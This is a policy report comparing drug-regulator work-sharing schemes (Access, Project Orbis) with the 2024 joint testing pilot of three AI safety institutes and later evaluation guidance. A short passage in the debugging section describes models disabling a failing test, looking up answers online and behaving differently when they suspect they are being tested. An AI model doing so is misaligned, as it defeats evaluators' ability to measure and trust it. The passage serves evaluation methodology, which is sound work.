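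Staff from all three agencies described the review in The Cancer Letter's *In a globe-spanning action, FDA and regulators in Australia, Canada jointly approve*. The two manufacturers, Eisai and Merck, agreed to the pilot and submitted three very similar applications, one in each country. Before the review began, the FDA discussed the main difficulties with the Australians and Canadians to make sure all three agencies saw the same problems.

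The evidence came from 94 women who had all received both drugs, so there was no comparison group. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 36 of them (38.3%, 95% confidence interval 29% to 49%). The reviewers also had to decide whether both drugs were contributing, since a combination that works no better than one of its ingredients only adds side effects. To do this, they had to look at other trials in which patients had taken a single drug.

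The FDA required the companies to submit the results for each patient, including every tumour measurement and laboratory value, and analysed these data itself. Its statisticians compared the combination with the single drugs using propensity scores, which adjust for differences between patients in separate trials. Canada and Australia did not require patient-level data. Their reviewers evaluated the companies' study reports and discussed the FDA's findings with its reviewers in a series of calls, some outside office hours because of the time difference.

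The companies had also used Real-Time Oncology Review, an FDA scheme that lets applicants submit trial data before the formal application is complete. The FDA finished its review in about three months, three months before its deadline, and the three agencies announced their approvals together.

Health Canada and the FDA didn't approve exactly the same use. All the women in the trial had metastatic cancer that had progressed after platinum-based chemotherapy, and Health Canada kept its wording closer to that group. The FDA also included women with incurable cancer that hadn't spread and women who had received a different chemotherapy, because it saw no scientific reason why they should respond differently. The reviewers had examined the same trial and talked throughout, so the difference came from how far each agency was willing to generalise beyond the women in the trial.

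It was also a favourable first case. Doctors already knew the side effects of both drugs, the trial was small, and the agencies agreed on the main decision. The calls revealed some differences between national rules, but the FDA's reviewers said these differences did not change the overall judgement of benefit and risk. The case therefore shows that three agencies can keep pace with each other, but it provides little evidence of how Orbis handles a serious dispute.

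### What a partner saves

The FDA saves no work through Orbis and takes on the coordination, so any savings go to the partners, whereas in Access the agencies share them. How much work each Orbis partner saves depends on how much of the review it still does itself.

Call that share *q*. Under the earlier first guess that a peer review takes 28% of the work of a full review, an agency does an average of 52% of a full review's work in a three-way Access review and 42% in a five-way one. An Orbis partner therefore saves more than it would in a three-way Access review only if *q* is below 0.52, and more than in a five-way one only if *q* is below 0.42.

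In 2019, Australia and Canada each evaluated the study reports themselves, so *q* was probably higher than that. A Type C partner that mainly checks a finished FDA review might reduce *q* to 0.28, the same as an Access peer reviewer, and save 72% of the work. But it has to wait for the FDA to finish, so it will be hard for a partner to get both an early decision and a large saving in work on any one drug.

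A Type A partner gets expertise that it couldn't easily afford. In 2023, according to de Claro, the FDA had more than 280 full-time oncology staff, including 95 oncologists and 40 statisticians, in about 18 teams, each for particular cancers. In 2019, according to The Cancer Letter, Australia had 12 people working on the clinical review of cancer drugs before approval, and Health Canada had about 40 reviewing new cancer drugs. An Australian reviewer who covers many kinds of tumour can consult an FDA team that works on only a few.

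A second review also gives some protection against mistakes. The invented error rates used for Access were 10% for a full review and 60% for reading only the report. At those rates, if the agencies' mistakes are independent, both miss a flaw 1% of the time when the partner does its own full review and 6% of the time when it only reads the FDA's report. The protection is weaker for a flaw that shows up only in the patient-level data, because a partner without those data can question the FDA's analysis but can't repeat it.

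### Who can join

Australia and Canada took part from the start in May 2019. Singapore and Switzerland joined in December 2019, Brazil in May 2020, the United Kingdom in January 2021 and Israel in July 2021. No other country joined for the next five years, although Pazdur said in 2025 that all the existing partners wanted Orbis to expand to more countries or other diseases.

In April 2026, the FDA was still telling interested countries that it was "unable to increase the number" taking part. But Japan joined on 10 September 2026, seven weeks after the FDA signed its new confidentiality commitment. Japan had been an observer since 2022, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which cited the health ministry's announcement. The EMA remains an observer.

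Japan's entry shows that the limit isn't absolute, but a regulator that has never worked with the FDA would find it much harder to join. The FDA has to study a newcomer's procedures and teach it its own, and the newcomer needs confidentiality agreements that cover the other partners too. Pazdur said staffing was one of the programme's main constraints. The oncology centre's report for 2025 lists an Orbis team of six, including de Claro, who also had other duties. Pazdur thought it might be more practical for other countries to rely on existing partners' decisions than to join.

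### Dependence on the FDA

The partners depend on the FDA first for the choice of drugs. When the programme began, *'Project Orbis' Oncology Pilot Eventually Will Target 'Major Impact' Applications*, in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the FDA's oncology centre would "hand-select" applications likely to change the standard of care. That standard is largely American. Singapore can propose a drug for a cancer that is common there and rare in the United States, but the FDA must agree and the company must be filing in the United States.

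The partners also depend on the FDA having enough people, which was in doubt through much of 2025. Two deputy directors of the oncology centre left in April, when the government was planning to lay off 3,500 FDA employees, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncology Center Of Excellence Deputy Directors Kluetz, Theoret Join US FDA Exodus*. Gingery (2026) reports in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* that, by the FDA's own count, a fifth of its reviewers left that year. That figure isn't specific to oncology, but if the cancer teams lost the same share of their 2023 staff, they lost about 56 people, slightly more than Australia and Canada's combined number of cancer-drug reviewers in 2019.

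Pazdur became head of the FDA's drug centre late in 2025, the fourth person in that post within a year, and Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reported his abrupt exit three weeks later. De Claro took over the oncology centre as acting director and became its permanent director in May 2026, according to Pink Sheet's *Match Made in Oncology*. This gave the Orbis partners about as much continuity as they could have hoped for, because he had coordinated the programme since 2019. Leadership above him has been less stable. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, resigned in 2026, and the agency still had an acting commissioner in November, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

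Orbis has continued through all this. The oncology centre counted 19 product approvals under the programme in 2025, and the MHRA approved drugs through it in April and June 2026. In December, OncLive's *FDA Accepts sBLAs for IV and Subcutaneous Pembrolizumab Monotherapy* (2026) reported that the FDA and several Orbis agencies were reviewing pembrolizumab for another group of women with endometrial cancer. The FDA is due to decide by 18 July 2027.

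These signs are reassuring about the programme's survival but less so about the quality of the help partners receive. If the FDA is short of reviewers, it must still review American applications, but it doesn't have to invite partners to meetings or answer their questions. Orbis could continue while more of its reviews became Type C, with partners receiving the documents and little else. A tired or inexperienced FDA team might also write a weaker review, and the smallest partners would be the least able to notice.

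### If the FDA stepped back

The partners could still approve cancer drugs, since each has its own reviewers and legal powers. They already make their own decisions. RAPS's *Study: Regulators often diverge from FDA on expedited oncology approvals* describes research that found other regulators approved the same cancer drugs under different legal frameworks and standards of evidence.

Five of the eight partners could move some of the work to Access. But cancer drugs often reach regulators with only early evidence, and Access doesn't allow conditional or provisional approvals. That rule would have kept out the 2019 endometrial cancer application, which Canada and Australia both approved subject to further trials. Access members would have to drop the rule or use the Promise pilot's faster timetable only for drugs with fuller data. The other three partners, Brazil, Israel and Japan, would need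 another arrangement.

Another partner could try to lead. It would need to obtain the patient-level data, analyse them, and staff the calls for everyone else, which would be hard for an agency with a few dozen cancer reviewers. Several agencies could split the task by type of cancer, with one building a lung-cancer team and another taking blood cancers. The partners know each other better since June 2025, when all of them met in person for the first time. The FDA's oncology centre reported that the meeting had helped them form partnerships that didn't run through the FDA.

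The timing of applications would be harder to replace. An Orbis invitation gives companies a reason to file in Canada or Switzerland within weeks of filing in the United States. If the invitation came from the Canadian or Swiss regulator, a company could more easily delay filing there until the American review was over.

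## What the medicines schemes have delivered

Drugs that go through Access or Orbis usually reach the partner regulators much sooner than other drugs do. Most of the gain comes from companies filing sooner, and less from agencies reviewing faster. The schemes' own effect is harder to determine, because companies and agencies choose which drugs go through them.

### How many drugs

Australia's TGA lists 40 Access approvals up to the start of 2025. The yearly number grew from one in 2018 to two in 2019, five in 2020 and ten in 2021, then fell to eight in 2022 and seven in both 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the 40 approvals are for new uses of existing drugs.

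In 2022, two medicines became the first with approval from all five agencies, according to the TGA notice *International work-sharing*. They were almost certainly faricimab, for two eye conditions, and asciminib, for a form of leukaemia, since these are the only drugs that the MHRA approved through Access that year and both are on the Australian list.

Totals for the whole consortium depend on how approvals are counted. It had approved 25 shared applications for new drugs by June 2023, but Skerritt and colleagues count 60 new active substances by the end of that year. Another 35 in six months is implausible, so the larger figure probably counts a drug once for each agency that approved it. The consortium has no single public list to check these totals against.

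In Britain, the MHRA's *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives* lists 13 approvals from May 2022 to October 2025, five of them in 2025. In July 2026 the MHRA added a licence change for the menopause drug elinzanetant. Eight of the 13 approvals were for new drugs. EFPIA, the European drug-industry federation, counts 188 new drugs that the MHRA approved between 2021 and 2025, so about 4% came through Access. The share is larger in Switzerland, where eight of the 40 new active substances approved in 2025 came through Access, according to Swissmedic's *Executive Summary* (2026). Eight of Swissmedic's 109 new uses also came through Access, up from about three the year before.

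Orbis handles more applications, even though it covers only cancer drugs. By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 Orbis applications, about a third of them for new drugs and most of the rest for new uses. Skerritt and colleagues report that at least one partner had also approved 88 of these, and that Canada (70) and Australia (64) had approved far more than the other partners. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* reports that Health Canada had reviewed nearly 80 Orbis applications by the end of 2025.

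Approvals through Orbis haven't risen everywhere. Pink Sheet reported in August 2025 that Britain's annual number had fallen since 2022. In Switzerland, 13 new uses came through Orbis in 2025, compared with about 14 in 2024, while the total number of new uses rose by more than half.

### Earlier filing and faster review

The broadest comparison comes from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research centre in London. Skerritt and colleagues bring its figures together. For each agency, CIRS compared the median drug in a scheme with the median drug outside it. The Access figures cover 2019 to 2023, and the Orbis figures compare cancer drugs with other cancer drugs. A negative number in the table means that the review took longer.

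| Agency | Access: days filed earlier | Access: review days saved | Orbis: days filed earlier | Orbis: review days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 | 27 | 395 | −23 |
| Canada | 272 | 5 | 165 | 77 |
| Singapore | 347 | 86 | 39 | 94 |
| Switzerland | 257 | 102 | 233 | 120 |
| Brazil | – | – | 90 | −50 |
| Israel | – | – | 75 | −2 |

Adding the median time saved by earlier filing to the median saved in review gives a rough estimate of the total gain, though medians don't add exactly. On that basis, earlier filing accounts for 98% of the gain from Access in Canada, 93% in Australia, 80% in Singapore and 72% in Switzerland. Access saved only five days in Canadian reviews, which is unsurprising because it has the same 300-day target as Health Canada's standard review.

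The TGA makes much the same case for Access. In a presentation to companies, it said that Access is valuable because it can "significantly improve the submission gap" with the FDA (TGA, 2026). It also said that Access needs to work for both the agency and companies, and that the agency was reviewing how the scheme operates after feedback from both.

The newest Swiss figures, for 2025, are mixed. The median new active substance took 395 days through Access and 480 through the standard national procedure. Swissmedic approved the Access drugs a median of 128 days after the FDA, compared with 485 days for all new active substances. But the Access reviews took a fifth longer than in 2024, and Access was the only procedure for new active substances in which the agency and the companies missed the time limits. The Access group had only eight drugs, so one or two difficult applications could account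 for much of the increase.

Earlier filing may partly explain the longer Orbis reviews in Australia, Brazil and Israel. When a company applies in Australia a year after applying to the FDA, it can submit the answers it has already given to the FDA's questions. If it applies within a month, the TGA has to work through the problems at the same time as the FDA. The evidence may also be thinner, since the TGA (2025) classed 27% of its Orbis submissions as provisional and only 24% as priority.

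Staffing may matter too. Citeline's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis* quotes a TGA official who said in 2022 that the programme had "exceeded our expectations" in encouraging early filing, but that resources and review processes remained a challenge. An Australian review that starts 395 days earlier and takes 23 days longer still ends about a year sooner, while Brazil's net gain is only about 40 days.

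Orbis's first-year results looked better than this. Between June 2019 and June 2020, the agencies received 60 applications for 16 projects and issued 38 approvals, 18 of them from the FDA. The median application reached a partner 0.6 months after it reached the FDA. Partners then approved drugs in a median of 4.4 months, almost as fast as the FDA's 4.2. However, 22 applications had not been approved by the end of the year. The median left out any slow reviews among them, which made the partners look faster than they were.

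Individual successes are even less reliable evidence. *Meeting report*, an account of an industry conference on faster reviews, describes a talk about Seagen's tucatinib, the first new drug approved through Orbis. The speaker reported that partner reviews were 50.8% shorter on average. This was one favourable case, and a conference speaker is unlikely to choose a disappointing one.

### The Swiss study of Orbis

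The most detailed analysis of one partner comes from Switzerland. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) compared 31 Orbis applications with 41 other cancer-drug applications, all filed with Swissmedic in 2020 and 2021. It is the source of two figures that often appear in accounts of Orbis, a filing gap of 33 days and a review 2.6 months shorter.

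The median Orbis application reached Swissmedic 33 days after the FDA (95% confidence interval 19 to 57), compared with 168 days for other applications (56 to 351). Swissmedic's median review time was 235.5 days for Orbis applications and 314 days for the others, a difference of 78.5 days. Earlier filing saved 135 days, so here too it accounts for about 63% of the total time saved.

The comparison of decisions covers all 41 ordinary applications but only 26 of the 31 in Orbis. If the other five were still under review, the Orbis median leaves out some slow cases. Including them would probably not change the result much, because five long reviews would move the median up by only two or three places in the ranking.

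A 2026 conference abstract, *Project Orbis: Does Regulatory Acceleration Translate to Faster Global Patient Access?*, gives the same Swiss gains of 135 and 78.5 days. Those figures are the differences between the medians above, so the abstract doesn't provide a second Swiss result. It also reports that Orbis reduced the median delay between FDA and Health Canada approvals by 175 days.

### What companies think of Access

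In autumn 2022, the drug-industry associations of the five Access countries sent a survey to 164 national affiliates of drug companies. They received 108 replies, 41 of them from affiliates that had been through an Access review. A company with offices in several countries could reply once from each, so these affiliates may belong to considerably fewer companies. Twelve of the 41 were Australian and only two were British.

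Of the 67 affiliates without experience of Access, 39% cited the risk that the agencies would reach different decisions, 37% found the process too complicated to manage, and 36% pointed to differences in national requirements. About half gave other reasons, such as not having a suitable drug.

Companies also risk different decisions when they file separately in each country. They may fear this risk more under Access because each agency hears the others' doubts during the review. This helps the regulators, but it gives a company with a borderline drug a reason to stay out.

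Of the 41 affiliates with experience, 78% rated the work-sharing phase good or excellent, and 66% said the agencies and companies had kept to the agreed milestones. The rest mentioned rolling questions and unexpected extra rounds. Only 12% said Access needed fewer resources from their local office than a national procedure, although 34% said it saved resources for the company's global organisation.

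Speed was the main demand. Among affiliates that had stayed out of Access, 78% said they would want it to be faster than a national review. Of all 108 respondents, 65% saw a benefit in a framework closer to Orbis. Some of those who disagreed said that Orbis timelines were less predictable and that the Access approach saves regulators more work.

A move towards Orbis would suit the companies better than the agencies, because companies gain from early approval even if reviewers save no effort, whereas the agencies set up Access to share a growing workload. The associations did not ask the regulators for their views. Some answers describe early Access reviews, done before the procedures became clearer, and all of them predate the Promise pilot.

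### Would these drugs have arrived early anyway?

Access can appear to bring filing forward even if no company has changed its plans. Suppose that companies will file ten drugs in Australia whatever the TGA does, five of them 60 days after the FDA application and the other five 500 days after it. If the five early drugs go through Access, the median gap is 60 days for those drugs and 500 days for the rest, so Access appears to bring filing forward by 440 days.

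Orbis figures are especially prone to this problem. A Type A application must reach the partner regulator within about a month of reaching the FDA, so a short gap is partly a condition of entry. Measuring the programme's effect would require knowing how many companies filed within that month but would otherwise have waited.

The FDA's review times are more direct evidence of selection. According to Skerritt and colleagues, the FDA approved Orbis drugs in a median of 215 days and other cancer drugs in 240. Orbis can't have caused the difference, because it only adds to the FDA's work. Skerritt and colleagues attribute the difference to priority review, which Orbis drugs generally receive. Some of the partners' faster reviews probably have the same cause.

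It is therefore fairer to compare an Orbis drug with one on a national fast track. In Switzerland in 2025, Type A Orbis reviews of new uses took a median of 222 days, compared with 383 under the standard procedure and 201 under the national fast track. The Orbis and fast-track medians cover only ten and seven applications respectively, so the 21-day difference means little, but they provide no evidence that Orbis reviews are faster than national fast-track reviews.

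Another test is whether the gap to the FDA shrinks across all the drugs a country receives. If the schemes only attract companies that would have filed early anyway, the overall median should stay the same. In Switzerland, the median gap for all new active substances fell from 322 days in 2021 to 177 in 2022. Swissmedic's *Executive Summary* (2023) attributes the fall mainly to Orbis, Access and temporary authorisations, which allow early use of promising drugs. The gap for drugs in the standard procedure widened from 445 to 524 days over the same period. Some early filers had probably moved to the newer routes, but that alone wouldn't have reduced the overall median.

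The overall gap then rose again, to 270 days in 2023, 323 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. Some of the 2025 increase may have arisen because Swissmedic took the foreign filing dates from public records for the first time instead of asking companies. Still, the typical new drug reached Switzerland later in 2025 than in 2021, even with both schemes running. Ten of the 40 new active substances in 2025 came through Access or Orbis, too few to determine the national median.

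Comparisons over time also reflect changes unrelated to work-sharing. Swissmedic shortened its approval times by more than 120 days between 2019 and 2021, and *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* suggests that fewer rounds of discussion about labels may have helped. Australian approval times peaked in July 2024 and then fell, which the TGA attributed to a smaller backlog. Zosso-Pavic and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing applications from the same two years, but they couldn't control which ones entered Orbis.

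The schemes probably persuade some companies to file earlier, though by less than the differences between medians suggest. The evidence that they speed up the review itself is weaker. A better test would compare the accepted applications with those that qualified for a scheme but that an agency turned down because it had no reviewers free. Those drugs would resemble the accepted ones more closely than the rest of the market does. The agencies presumably know which applications these were.

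### From approval to patients

In most of these countries, a public body decides after approval whether a drug is worth its price, a step called health technology assessment. Few patients can get an expensive cancer drug until a public health system agrees to pay for it. The median price of Orbis drugs was about US$20,000 a month, according to *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs*, a study of approvals from May 2019 to November 2023.

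The study found that 81 of the FDA's 244 cancer-drug approvals in that period had gone through Orbis. Where the gain in overall survival was known, the median was 4.1 months for Orbis drugs and 2.7 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). In both groups, the drugs delayed disease progression by a median of 2.6 months more than the comparison treatment. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* cites other research that found a greater benefit from Orbis drugs, especially those with priority review. It is therefore still uncertain whether drugs selected for impressive early results are better than others.

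Funding bodies reached very different conclusions about medicines approved through Orbis. Scotland's recommended all 14 of the British approvals it assessed, while NICE, which covers England, recommended six of 15. Canada's gave conditional support to 44 of 49.

The median wait between approval and a NICE recommendation rose from 137 days in 2021 to 302 days in 2023. The rise may reflect earlier approvals rather than slower decisions by NICE. If a regulator approves a drug five months earlier and the funding body keeps to its original schedule, the wait grows by five months but the patient still gets the drug on the same day.

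The 2026 abstract reports this kind of result for Canada, where economic assessment and provincial funding cancelled out the time Orbis had saved. Ontario has since started a programme to fund some cancer drugs sooner. In the 2022 survey of Access companies, 33 of the 41 experienced affiliates said that Access had made no difference to the timing of pricing and reimbursement, and six reported an improvement.

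### Reviewer hours and the quality of decisions

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many reviewer hours either scheme saves. Skerritt and colleagues list savings in agency resources among the benefits of Access, and the TGA says that Orbis brings efficiencies, but neither gives a number. Review times don't measure these savings, because a Canadian reviewer who spends half as many hours on an Access drug may still finish on day 300 and use the spare time for other applications. The regulators would need to record the hours spent on each assessment and peer review to replace the earlier estimate of a 48% saving for three agencies with a measured figure.

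Evidence on the quality of decisions is almost as scarce. Zosso-Pavic and colleagues found that Swissmedic and the FDA reached the same decision on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%) and 31 of 41 other applications (76%). They conclude that Orbis increased agreement, but a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +25 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with less agreement. Swissmedic approved similar shares of the two groups (77% and 76%), which gives no sign that working with the FDA made it more lenient.

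Agreement is also a poor measure of quality, since two agencies can make the same mistake. A more useful study would follow the drugs for several years and compare how often regulators had to withdraw them, restrict their use or add serious warnings. Access may be too small for that. If one drug in 20 later needed a serious new warning, that would be about two of the 40 entries on the Australian list, and even a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

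## Three AI institutes run the same test: the 2024 pilot and the common methods that followed

The Access agencies divide up each dossier, so they seldom find out whether two teams working separately on the same data would get the same result. The AI institutes started with that question. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same model and compared their scores. This saved no work, since one institute could have run the tests for all three, but it showed how much the results of three competent teams could differ.

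### The model and the tests

The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with open weights, so none needed special access. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded settings such as the temperature and the maximum answer length. They used two software packages for running tests, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, partly to discuss how to make such tools work together.

All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. Some of the SQuAD 2.0 passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then say so instead of inventing one. The American institute also ran MMMLU, which tests knowledge in 14 languages.

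The Network's members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members accepted this because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
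|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2% | no change | no change |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| SQuAD prompt: solved examples | 4 | none | none |
| SQuAD prompt: written reasoning | no | no | yes |
| SQuAD prompt: instructions | basic | basic | prescriptive |

### The mistake in the maths test

The institutes had tried to run GSM8K in nearly the same way. Each put eight solved examples in the prompt and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower.

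A low score can mean that the model got the problems wrong or that the tester missed correct answers. To find out which, the institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to output parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text.

If the correct answer is 1200 and the model ends with "so the farm earns $1,200 a week", a program that expects a bare number at the end will mark it wrong. An answer can also be marked wrong because the token limit was too low and cut it off. Anyone reading the log can see that the model was right, or that its text stops mid-sentence, and can find the rule responsible in the code.

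With the settings aligned, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Llama's implied failure rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than six in ten of the recorded failures came from the test rather than the model. The original score doesn't look suspicious by itself, and if Singapore had been the only institute to test Llama, colleagues reading its report could easily have accepted it. This is a reason to consider using a rerun as peer review.

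The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The published margins match one standard error (a measure of how much chance affects a score) for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The gap is twice that, which is near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. The institutes counted the results as aligned and didn't explain the gap. The British team may have used different solved examples.

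### Three prompts for the reading test

The SQuAD scores differed by up to 9.4 points, although the institutes reported no error this time. They had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four solved examples. The American team gave detailed instructions, asked for written reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark.

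SQuAD's scoring method helps explain why instructions matter. Precision, *P*, is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference answer is "10th century" and the model writes "It was in the 10th century". The scoring program ignores "the", so two of the five remaining words match. Precision is 0.4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.57. If the prompt asks for the shortest possible phrase and the model writes "10th century", F1 is 1, even though both answers give the same information.

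The American team changed both the instructions and the written reasoning, so the pilot can't show how much each contributed to the team's lead. Separating their effects would have required another run with the detailed instructions but no written reasoning.

The American result is the one to use for judging what Llama can do in skilled hands. The British result is probably a better guide for someone who will type in a plain question and read the reply. None of the three scores is the correct one, so the institutes reported the range of scores along with the prompts behind them.

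The Network included SQuAD to measure how readily a model invents answers, but the F1 score averages the questions that have an answer with those that don't. A model can raise its average by phrasing its correct answers more briefly, without inventing fewer answers. Someone worried about invented answers would need separate scores for the two kinds of question, which the institutes didn't publish.

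On MMMLU, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had given the model reasoning examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may explain some of the gap. At an online roundtable, members suggested working with native speakers and writing the examples in each language. Testing in many languages gives countries a more obvious reason to cooperate than a maths test, which any of them could run alone.

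### Using another institute's score

Suppose a British team tests a second model on SQuAD with the British prompt, and the model scores 78. An official choosing the higher-scoring model would pick Llama based on its American result, 82.7, but the second model based on Llama's British result, 73.3. Both Llama results are accurate and come from government institutes, but only the British one used the same prompt as the second model's test.

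Statistical margins of error don't account for differences in prompts or mistakes in code. Canada's AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. That interval shows only how the score might change with a different set of similar questions. The American and British SQuAD scores were 9.4 points apart, although their margins were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Singapore's maths score was wrong, and using more questions would have narrowed its margin without correcting the score.

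The Canadian institute therefore wants evaluators to publish much more than a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest among the items to include. If a judge model did the grading, evaluators should also publish its version and prompt.

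With that information, the official in the example could see that the American and British scores were not comparable, but might not have discovered Singapore's mistake. A team can describe its prompt and temperature accurately and still have a faulty parser. To catch that kind of error, another institute needs the code and logs, or has to run the test itself.

Sharing these was easy in 2024 because the model and the tests were public. Sharing a test about biological weapons or a new way around a model's safeguards is harder. The Canadian institute would keep such material from the public, along with a large part of any test set that developers might otherwise use for training. It would allow some of this material to be shared securely with trusted bodies, including the Network's members.

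### What the members agreed in San Diego

The Network's members discussed these problems again in December 2025, when they met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February 2026, AISI published eight points of agreement and five open questions.

Several of the points would have helped in the pilot. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts. Tests should account for different languages and cultures. The members also want reports to describe each evaluation separately and present the main findings in terms policymakers can understand.

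These principles are broad enough that two institutes could follow all of them and still write different SQuAD prompts. The American government called the result a "preliminary consensus" in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It said it was taking part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

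Individual members then took on most of the open questions. Canada wrote about what evaluators should share. France's INESIA wrote about how to set priorities when money and time are limited. It recommended that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them, and the European Union's AI Office wrote about the risks that a test addresses. This is a modest form of work-sharing, since the members divided up essays rather than the testing of a model.

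The members could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. The American institute has published one, but the Network has no common template. The medicines regulators, by contrast, had a common dossier layout years before Access existed.

### The 2026 best-practice document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published fuller guidance, *Best Practice*. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they didn't develop) and limited it to existing tests with automatic scoring.

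An evaluator should first decide why it is running a test and define exactly what it wants to measure. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is a better definition than "scientific intelligence" because it limits what anyone can claim from the score. The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that measures that ability, has enough questions and is neither too easy nor too hard. It should also consider whether the model may have seen the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. GSM8K served well enough for comparing institutes, although by these standards it would have been a poor choice for comparing the best models of 2024.

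To keep results comparable, the Network says scoring should always use the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. A faulty parser breaks the scoring rule, whereas the different SQuAD prompts are allowed if the purpose justifies them. The token limit is less clear-cut. It affects how the model produces its answer rather than how the answer is scored, but a limit that cuts off correct solutions makes the score hard to interpret whatever the purpose.

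#### Elicitation

Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. The danger is that the evaluator adjusts the prompt to fit the particular questions in the test. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning the prompt and settings
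- the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at while tuning

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and an institute tries 20 prompts on 125 of them. All 20 prompts have the same true success rate, 80%. The standard error on 125 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 125), or 3.6 points. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, and reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by seven points. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. The institute can remove the exaggeration by testing the winning prompt on questions that were not used to choose it.

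Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. Using 125 questions for the final score instead of all 500 doubles the standard error from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more. Institutes working together would also have to agree on the split, or one might tune its prompt on the questions another used for its final score.

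The institutes didn't report whether the American team tuned its SQuAD prompt on separate questions, but tuning on the test questions could explain very little of its lead. With a standard error of 0.3 points, picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts would add only about half a point.

The guidance also covers settings that didn't feature much in the pilot. A model can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests. Two companies may offer the same open model with different limits on text length, or with the weights stored at lower precision to save money. Evaluators should record the provider and whether the model's safeguards were on, and run each question several times. If they use a model to grade answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades.

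#### Debugging

The Network tells evaluators to start with small runs and to look for faults throughout the test. They should keep the full logs, labelled with the model version, the settings and the exact code version, because an average score hides most problems. They should read the transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and use software to search the rest if there are too many to read. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores. This would probably have made Singapore's 89.9% look odd, if the developer had used similar settings.

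Some faults come from the model's own behaviour. It may look up the answers online, disable a test that its program fails, or behave differently when the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, and reporting any transcript in which the model mentions being tested. A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it, and the Network still regards measuring this as an open research problem.

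All of this is advice to a single evaluator about its own work. In the pilot, three institutes found the mistake by reading one another's logs, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to share logs. After the pilot, the institutes also suggested preregistration, in which testers agree on the method before collecting any data. This would give joint tests something like the evaluation plan that Access agencies settle before a company files. The Network calls preregistration best practice in the document's glossary but doesn't make it one of the steps.

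### The American draft behind it

For much of the detail, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated benchmark tests. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's July document cites the draft, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The members' common method therefore depends partly on a text that one member can change alone, much as the Orbis partners depend on the FDA's reviews. The dependence is weaker here because the advice is voluntary and any institute can keep using the version it prefers.

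Researchers at Princeton argued in their comments to NIST that reliability should be a goal of evaluation as well as accuracy. For example, suppose two models each score 80% over many runs of a 100-question test. One solves the same 80 questions every time, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each question. A user can learn which tasks to give the first model but has to check everything the second one does. Repeated runs reveal this difference only if the evaluator reports results for each question.

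### What the guidance leaves out

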